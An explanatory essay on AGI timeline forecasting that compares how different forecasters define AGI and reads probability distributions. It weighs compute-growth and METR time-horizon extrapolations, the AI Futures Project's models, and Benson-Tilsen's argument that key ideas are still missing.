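# Arguments against confident short AI timelines

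## What is being forecast, and what counts as a short or a long timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, including making discoveries. Forecasters call an estimate of when it will arrive a timeline, and published timelines disagree by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a short one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they expect AI good enough to replace an AI company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about preventing AI from destroying humanity, has a much longer timeline. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put even odds on AGI by roughly 2075. Timelines affect which plans people pursue to prevent such a catastrophe, and Benson-Tilsen thinks too much of their effort goes into plans that help only if AGI comes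 within ten years.

Much of the gap between short and long timelines reflects real disagreement about how minds and machines work. But some of it arises because people are forecasting different events, or reporting different numbers from similar probability distributions.

### What would count as AGI

Benson-Tilsen defines AGI by how a system gets its effects. He says humanity changed the planet by working out how to work things out, learning a great deal that way, and using the results to build powerful things. An AGI, in his definition, is a machine that has very large effects in the same way. He would not call a narrow program AGI if it searched through arrangements of atoms and found a way to manufacture with atomic precision, even though it might transform the world or end it. The definition comes with no test, which is a weakness because two people could watch the same machine for years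 and disagree about whether it was working things out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI specialists and skilled forecasters. It defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

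The Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, and if so, in which year. The experts' much-quoted median of 2050 therefore assumes that the panel agrees this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A footnote in the same write-up has a looser version, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top humans on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version includes no percentages and no limit on cost.

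A system could meet the panel's definition but not Benson-Tilsen's if the tenth of tasks it cannot do are the ones that require new ideas. A machine that worked things out as humanity does might still fail the panel's definition if it stayed in the laboratory because it was too expensive to sell.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded, has mostly given up on the word. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), "AGI" serves only as a loose label for a bundle of milestones, and the group forecasts the milestones themselves:

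- Automated Coder: an AI company would sooner lose every human programmer it has than give up AI for programming.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model, this means that the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
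- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that when the group's members do say AGI, they mean TED-AI. Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher are milestones for work inside AI companies, so somebody could expect both very soon and still think that most other office work won't be automated for years.

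Other sources use these terms differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which is far below matching top experts in everything. Abram Demski, who argues the short side in Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), uses "AGI" for the fairly general AI that already exists and "ASI" for the AI that worries Benson-Tilsen. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do the first could presumably do the second, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the question was phrased.

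The concept is still useful. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *broad timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountainside. They can see it clearly from below and plan around it, but once the mist begins to gather, they can't say at which step they entered it. Ord thinks it is "already getting a bit misty".

### Reading a timeline

A forecaster who says "AGI in 2031" almost never means that year and no other. Behind the number there is, or ought to be, a probability for every year, including some probability that AGI never comes. Here is an invented forecaster's:

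| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year | Chance in that year if it has not come before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% | 17% |
| 2030 | 9% | 49% | 15% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% | 12% |
| Later or never | 45% | | |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AGI, called the mode, is 2028, but they think there is a 72% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. The median, the point at which the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50%, falls in 2031. Timelines usually have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a century, and this long tail makes the median later than the mode.

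The last column, often the most revealing, gives the chance per year, assuming the event has not already happened. Its entry for 2028 is 20% because 18 points of probability fall in that year out of the 90 still left when it begins. If the chance per year were a steady 10%, the most likely year would always be the next one, while the median would lie in the seventh year. A 60% chance within five years, the figure that Benson-Tilsen attributes to Demski, works out at about 17% a year if spread evenly. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate in 2023 was 3% to 10% over the following ten to fifteen years, or at most about 1% a year. Demski, however, expects the chance per year to fall sharply after 2030, because spending on computing cannot keep growing at its present pace and because failure by then would itself count against the current approach. If 2030 passed without the event, he would therefore have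 to conclude that he had been wrong about something, whereas a person with a flat 10% a year would not learn much.

Confusing a forecast's mode, its most likely year, with its median has caused much misunderstanding. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction, but 2027 was the authors' most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written for the launch by co-author Scott Alexander, explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, that other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and that changing the date would have been annoying. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave much the same account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When the group published new medians, several newspapers compared them with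 the old most likely year and reported a retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to that comparison and to the suggestion that the authors had ever been confident of 2027.

Lifland and colleagues are more confident now. In November 2026 they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

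### Short, long and confident

"Short" and "long" have changed meaning along with the forecasts. Ord recounts that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next thirty. By 2026, "short" often meant two to five years, and many people on the long side expected human-level AI in ten or twenty. Today, we can reasonably call a timeline long if it implies that AGI is more likely than not to be over a decade or two away. A confident short timeline implies that AGI is more likely than not to arrive within about five to ten years.

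People who forecast short timelines differ in how confident they are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduces, for what amounts to TED-AI, was much more spread out. Its most likely year was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

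People who doubt short timelines may hold any of three views, which both sides confuse. The first is that AGI is far off, which is itself a confident forecast and needs evidence of an obstacle that will take decades to remove. The second, milder view is that AGI is probably not near, which leaves room for, say, a 30% chance of it within ten years. The third is that no one is justified in being confident that AGI is near, whether or not it is.

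That last claim, about the state of the evidence, is the one Benson-Tilsen presses hardest. He also thinks AGI is probably not near. But he told Demski that an estimate of 15% by 2030 would have struck him as merely mistaken, whereas 60% baffled him because he didn't know what anyone could have seen to justify it. He argues that general intelligence probably needs several insights into how to build a thinking system, and that there is no strong evidence that people have most of them. He concludes that everyone is fairly ignorant of the date, and that a forecast made in such ignorance should be "smeared out" over many years.

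If AGI arrived in 2028, the view that it was far off would be false. The claim that confidence in short timelines was unjustified could still be true, since people can be right without good reason. But it would look weaker, because an early arrival is what we would expect if the confident forecasters had good evidence. Refuting the claim would require showing that the evidence for a short timeline was good before AGI arrived. Anyone who thinks the evidence is thin also lacks good grounds for ruling out 2028. Ord accepts this. He recommends a broad probability distribution over arrival dates to nearly everyone, and his own has a median of 2038, with a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in the next five years.

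Demski doesn't accept that spreading probability over many years is the modest default. He imagines two people watching water rise behind a dam and disagreeing about how tall the dam is. The water has risen exponentially for a long time and is now several feet deep. Anyone who insists that it is very unlikely to overflow in the next five years, because that would be a coincidence, is assuming that the dam is very tall.

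### How developers make a language model

The dispute centres on large language models. Each is a neural network, a calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers.

In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. To predict well across physics papers, court rulings and computer code, the network has to learn a great deal of what the writers knew. Demski thinks this method can reach, at most, whatever people can produce in bulk.

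Training on human ratings comes next. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first famous product of this stage. This training raises the limit on the quality of the model's answers, because people can recognise a better answer than they could write. Demski adds that the limit is lower in practice, because raters often work in haste and the second network only partly captures their judgement.

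Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, does not need human raters. Developers collect problems that a computer can grade, such as sums with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct results. Nobody has to write out a solution beforehand, and a computer can grade solutions far better than any a human could produce. Developers also hope that the reasoning habits the model learns will carry over to problems no computer can grade. They do to some extent, but how far they carry over is one of the main points in dispute.

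A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can still learn from the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given the rules of a newly invented card game can play it for the rest of the conversation. The next conversation starts from the same parameters as before. Developers can save notes and feed them back in, or train a new version, but neither amounts to continual learning, the lasting improvement a human employee gets from months on the job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements in models increasingly come from the training stages after pretraining and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer.

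### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems can now do much more than the chatbots of 2023 could. Researchers often measure progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on the software tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the longest horizon at 80% success rose from an hour and a half to just over three hours between April and May 2026, and that figure is now seven months old. AI often completes enormous software projects when the results are easy and cheap to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on such work at around twenty times the one on METR's tasks. In mathematics, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems reached gold-medal scores on International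 Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR also estimates that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. AI's abilities are uneven, though, and Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

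## How do forecasters justify a high chance of AGI within fifteen years?

Nobody can calculate from first principles what a machine would need in order to do all the intellectual work people can, so forecasters who expect AGI soon extrapolate from trends. They choose something that has been rising steadily, such as the computing power that goes into AI or the length of task AI can finish, pick a level at which they think AGI or something close to it would arrive, and work out when the trend will get there. Picking the level is usually the weakest step. But these trends have been so steep that even a large mistake about the level often moves the date by only a year or two, so a forecaster can be very unsure what AGI requires and still think it likely within fifteen years.

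### How fast the inputs are growing

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has an argument of this kind that requires almost no knowledge of how minds work. It starts from growth rates, which he discussed in June 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Developers can put more into AI by buying better chips, spending more on chips, or finding better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing. Forecasters multiply the gains from all three to get what they call effective compute. Shulman cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, training budgets about every six months, and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year.

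Over one year, chips improved by a factor of about 1.4, budgets grew by a factor of 4 and algorithms improved by a factor of at least 2, so effective compute grew about elevenfold. Better chips alone would take between six and seven years to produce a tenfold increase. Shulman singled out spending as "really off-trend".

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the effective compute needed for AGI lies somewhere within the next twelve tenfold increases, and considers each equally likely. If better chips were the only source of growth, the chance of AGI would be a little over 1% a year. At the growth rates Shulman gave, it is about 9% a year. The second figure is higher because developers get through the possibilities seven times as fast, not because the forecaster has learned anything about intelligence.

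Budgets can't quadruple every year for long. Suppose they stop growing at the end of 2030, while chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rates as before. Counting from the start of 2027, our forecaster gives a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The chance then rises by just under four percentage points a year, reaching 76% by the end of 2041.

These figures depend mostly on the assumption that scaling and tuning present methods would produce AGI within twelve tenfold increases. A forecaster who sees an even chance that no amount of scaling and tuning would be enough has to halve every figure, which leaves 38% by 2041 from this route. Someone who thinks, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen does, that present methods very probably lack several essential ideas would cut the figures much further. The growth rates can't settle that disagreement, but they do imply that anyone who gives present methods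 a fair chance of working should expect to find out fairly soon.

More recent evidence has shifted credit from computing power to algorithms. The algorithmic estimate that Shulman cited came mainly from image recognition. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A year later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Kaplan says that public estimates of this number have typically been too high.

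That total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, whose analysis of computing growth Demski relies on, points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in AI and subtracting what extra computing can explain. If they overestimated the computing, they underestimated algorithmic progress, and AI would slow less than they expect once budgets stop growing. Flat budgets would more than halve the pace at which developers get through tenfold increases if algorithms improve twofold a year, but would reduce it by only about 40% if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

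The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the inputs depend on each other. Shulman noted that developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that some apparent efficiency gains are available only to those who can afford a very large training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The design might save a tenth of the compute on a small training run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many improvements are like that, some apparent progress in algorithms is a delayed effect of spending, and would stop some time after the spending stopped. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

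Kaplan's article also offers evidence that pretraining is still improving models. It includes a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had published the equivalent for OpenAI a month earlier. Loss has kept falling at both companies. Since reinforcement learning doesn't affect this measure, recent progress can't all be due to training models on problems with checkable answers.

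### Extrapolating time horizons

Shulman's argument concerns the inputs to AI development, while METR, an evaluation organisation, tries to measure the resulting capabilities. It assembles a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people attempt them. It measures each task's difficulty by the average time of the successful human attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%. An AI with a twelve-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person twelve hours.

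Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured 50% horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally. The model could do nearly everything in the test set, so METR had few harder tasks left to locate its limit, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

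METR has since added much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. It has been doubling faster lately. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for November.

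In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about three hours. Kokotajlo's current median estimate is that an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, requires an 80% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one work-year. Going from 3 hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours in mid-2029, after 37 or 38 months.

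| Time per doubling | 80% horizon reaches one work-year | 80% horizon reaches ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | early 2029 | early 2030 |
| 4 months | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| 7 months | late 2031 | late 2033 |
| 12 months | late 2035 | end of 2038 |
| 19 months | early 2041 | mid-2046 |

The horizon would take fifteen years to reach one work-year if each doubling took a little over 19 months, nearly three times as long as the average since 2019 and about five times as long as at the recent pace. Making the target ten times longer would delay reaching it by only about a year at the recent pace. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and this moved his date for reaching it about six months earlier.

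Errors in METR's measurements matter less than one might expect, for the same reason. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in METR's human times, some of which rest on a handful of attempts and others on educated guesses. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the extrapolated date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

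Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises the deeper problem that equal multiples of human time needn't be equally hard for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the past growth in horizons required little improvement in the models. Outside that range, he found that difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes, and the best models' 50% horizons passed the range long ago. But the extrapolation runs through several stretches of the scale that nobody has tested yet, and the assumption may fail there too.

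The trend could slow because AI has less to learn from on long tasks. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and an attempt at a year-long project takes far longer than an attempt at an hour-long one and gives feedback only once, at the end. People have also written far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. But somebody who can run a three-month project can often run a two-year one without learning much that is new, and if the same is true of AI, later doublings could come faster than earlier ones. Nobody has good evidence about which effect will be larger, so forecasters have no special reason to expect the pace to stay exactly as it is or to fall to a fifth of its present rate.

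The bigger gap is between a work-year horizon and AGI. The trend is based on tasks that METR can score, and developers can build training problems for most of them. METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

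None of this contradicts the horizon trend, but it means the trend could reach one work-year in 2029 with AI that can write any program whose results a computer can check, yet still can't decide which programs are worth writing. To predict AGI from the trend, a forecaster also has to assume either that judgement will improve along with other abilities, or that AI that excels at programming will help researchers find whatever is missing.

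### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has tried to turn such reasoning into an explicit calculation, which it has had to rebuild more than once. The version that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's researchers thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, starting from fifteen minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. The project gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

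A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the code line by line that summer and thought little of it. His most damaging point concerned the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65 and so on, the times add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the AI has gone through infinitely many doublings and can do tasks of any length. That total doesn't depend on the starting horizon. One reader changed the starting horizon from fifteen minutes to fifteen nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that is supposed to extrapolate from what AI can do should depend more on what AI can do. The model also included no range of uncertainty around the assumed 10%, although few numbers affected its results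 more.

The authors chose the curve partly because a person who can handle projects of any length has, in METR's terms, an unlimited horizon. An AI that matched people in this respect would have to grow faster than any ordinary exponential at some point. That is a decent argument that growth eventually speeds up, but it doesn't establish when or by how much, and the forecast depended on both.

Another of their reasons was mistaken. They wrote that companies used to hold finished models back for longer, about seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for xAI's Grok 3, and that allowing for this would make progress look more like the faster curve. But if the older models were ready long before they came out, more time passed between the old and new models than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower.

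Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, checked titotal's article for errors before it was published, agreed with some of the criticism and promised changes. He withdrew the argument about release dates, and a revised version that June put a range around the 10%. He still disagreed with titotal about method, particularly about whether a model based on so little data is worth building. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which also simulates how AI's help with research changes the pace of progress.

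The worst of titotal's objections therefore apply to code that nobody uses now, and they never applied to the plain extrapolation in the table above, which has no accelerating curve. The general worry remains, though, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. First, it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential, which can lead to vastly different dates.

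To address this, they added two other ways of estimating the date. One uses AI companies' revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay for what AI can really do. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, into the tens of billions of dollars, and its programming tool Claude Code passed $2.5 billion within nine months of release. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

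In the simplest version, the forecaster subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

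The method's great advantage is that its target, an uplift of 20, is much easier to connect with replacing programmers than a horizon of some number of hours is. But nobody knows what the uplift is today. METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks that is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. With the other assumptions unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and in the autumn of 2027 if it is 4.

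The evidence for the growth rate is also shaky. Surveys of Anthropic's employees showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, came at the end of the period, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five, partly out of deference to colleagues. People who work at an AI company may well overrate how much AI helps them. The authors point out that this would distort the growth rate much only if the exaggeration grew over time. But excitement about AI has been growing, so a growing exaggeration is plausible.

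All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is only somewhat encouraging because horizons, revenue and uplift all draw on the same few models over the same couple of years, and largely on their skill at programming. If programming turns out to be a special case, all three methods will be wrong for the same reason.

The group's median dates for an Automated Coder moved steadily closer over eight months:

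| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, the authors disagreed considerably about how late an Automated Coder could arrive, a difference their medians didn't show. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, reached 90% only in 2050, and Lifland only in 2070. Lifland had a short median but still took seriously the possibility that it would take decades for a machine to replace programmers.

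In November, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They reached their 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, by several routes:

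- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending a chart of how much of its research work Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gives the latest date, mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

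The last of these deserves the least trust. When actual events fall in the outer 4% of a model's predictions within three months, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong somewhere, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the fault and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions. They deserve some credit for publishing the miss. The model predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so its failure gives sceptics of short timelines little support.

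Still, one company's estimate was the main thing that moved them, and outsiders can't check it properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A figure of 1.3 would make the case for 2027 much weaker but would hardly change the case for AGI within the next fifteen years.

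### What could stretch the forecast

Abram Demski expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, and his argument is one of the better reasons to put some probability on long timelines. In his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he attributes much of AI's recent pace to investors who keep paying for training runs ten times larger than the last, a trend he thinks may falter from 2028. Without it, whatever curve a forecaster was using gets "really stretched out". AI that would have arrived in 2031 on the old trend might then be only one tenfold increase away but still take many more years to arrive. The slowdown could come sooner if investors pull back and AI companies have to rely on revenue from their products.

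Such a sharp drop puzzled Benson-Tilsen, who asked why Demski didn't give each year the same independent 10% chance of AGI. Demski's view requires believing that the next few years are special.

Slower spending makes them somewhat special. At the growth rates given earlier in this section, flat budgets would slow the growth of effective compute by 40% to 57%, and a yearly chance of 17% would fall to roughly 7% to 10%. That drop is considerable, but not as steep as the one Demski describes.

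The rest of the fall in his yearly chance has to come from what he would learn if AGI did not arrive by the end of 2030. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives deep learning a 75% chance of being able to produce the kind of AI he has in mind, and an 80% chance of doing so by the end of 2030 if it can. Multiplying these gives his 60%. If 2030 then passes without that AI, he should lower the 75% to 37.5%, because deep learning would probably have produced it by then if it could. His yearly chance falls because he now doubts deep learning as well as the budget.

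So the sharp split is coherent, and Benson-Tilsen's complaint is really an objection to the 80%. A forecaster can expect to learn that much from the next few years only if he is already confident that deep learning will work quickly if it works at all. Kaplan's account of where progress has come from makes the split look less natural than it did in 2025. If better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs, the end of the spending boom is a less obvious turning point.

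The dispute about how the yearly chance of AGI changes over time matters little to a fifteen-year forecast. Benson-Tilsen's urn, with a 10% chance each year, gives a 41% chance within five years and 79% within fifteen. A forecast like Demski's, with 60% in the first five years and, say, 3% a year for the next ten, gives about 70% within fifteen. The two forecasts differ much more about 2030 than about 2040. Anyone who wants a low chance within fifteen years has to reject both and say that the yearly chance is small now and will stay small. Benson-Tilsen does say this, because he thinks that what the companies are scaling up is mostly not what leads to AGI, a reason that doesn't depend on their budgets.

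People could also slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that they won't, beyond what companies already do. Late in 2026, the funder Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre how likely it was that laws or agreements among companies would deliberately delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The panel gave a 19% chance of such a delay lasting a year or more, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

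The panel thought short delays would be much easier to achieve than long ones. Some members thought that companies' existing precautions might already have caused a month's delay. A long delay would probably need a government to impose it, and they thought governments would be more likely to act after AI had caused a catastrophe. It would also depend on China, because the United States can slow down on its own only for as long as its lead lasts. The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. When asked, in effect, how likely a one-year delay was to become a two-year delay, they gave answers from 17% to 80%.

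The panel also split over how likely the US government was to cause a delay of at least a month. Four members put the chance at 25% to 30%, and four at 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest, presumably because a government with only a year to notice the problem, agree on a law and enforce it will often fail.

Oscar combined the panel's figures with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts and found that pacing delayed the median date for TED-AI by seven to nine months. His calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI is coming quickly or slowly, which he doubts because slower progress gives legislators more time to act. The delay matters to somebody deciding what to do before 2029. In Oscar's example, accounting for pacing raises a forecaster's probability that TED-AI won't arrive by the end of 2028 from about 20% to about 40%. But a delay of that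 size changes almost nothing over fifteen years. Deliberate pacing would have to last for many years to push TED-AI past 2041, and the panel evidently didn't expect that, since it saw only a 19% chance of one year's delay.

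## What is the argument that important ideas are still missing?

Forecasts based on trends assume that more of what AI companies are already doing will eventually produce AGI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts this, and set out his reasons in July 2025 in his exchange with Abram Demski. In slightly different words, the argument runs:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Hardware does not contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge.
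3. So, before we look at any evidence, AGI is probably a long way off. People can find such ideas given time, but they can't find many in a couple of years.
4. There is no strong body of evidence that we already have all or most of the ideas.
5. We should therefore be very unsure when AGI will come, though recent progress should make us expect it somewhat sooner. Being that unsure means spreading probability over many years, which gives a long timeline.

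An algorithmic idea is an insight into how to build a system that learns or thinks. Benson-Tilsen's examples in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* include gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters slightly to reduce its errors, and universal computation, the discovery that a single machine can run any program. He thinks such ideas come mostly from a few exceptional thinkers, and often have to come in order because one makes the next possible. Most people never have one, so giving researchers ten times as much spare time would not produce ideas ten times as fast.

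He answers Carl Shulman's argument about growing inputs in the same way. He says Shulman's reasoning is valid if developers are scaling up everything AGI needs. They have bought vastly more computing power, but the number of exceptional thinkers working on the nature of intelligence has grown much less, and many new researchers are varying or enlarging existing ideas.

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and another 40% to 45% over the following 45 or so, which put his median near 2075. He included part of the 3% to 10% only in case his whole view was wrong. He thought some ideas were clearly missing, but he didn't know how many, and the last might be only a couple of decades away, so he expected the chance per year to rise later. In 2025, he gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by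 2030. In the comments under the exchange, he put his own figure at around 0.5% to 1%.

### "Nothing is blocking it" and "we just need X"

People often tell Benson-Tilsen that researchers have cleared the obstacles that used to stand between AI and AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. He replies in the 2023 essay that bridges carry weight because somebody worked out how to make them do it, not just because nothing is stopping them. He argues that most programs don't start gaining new abilities without limit, and that our failure to name an obstacle is no reason to think a particular program will.

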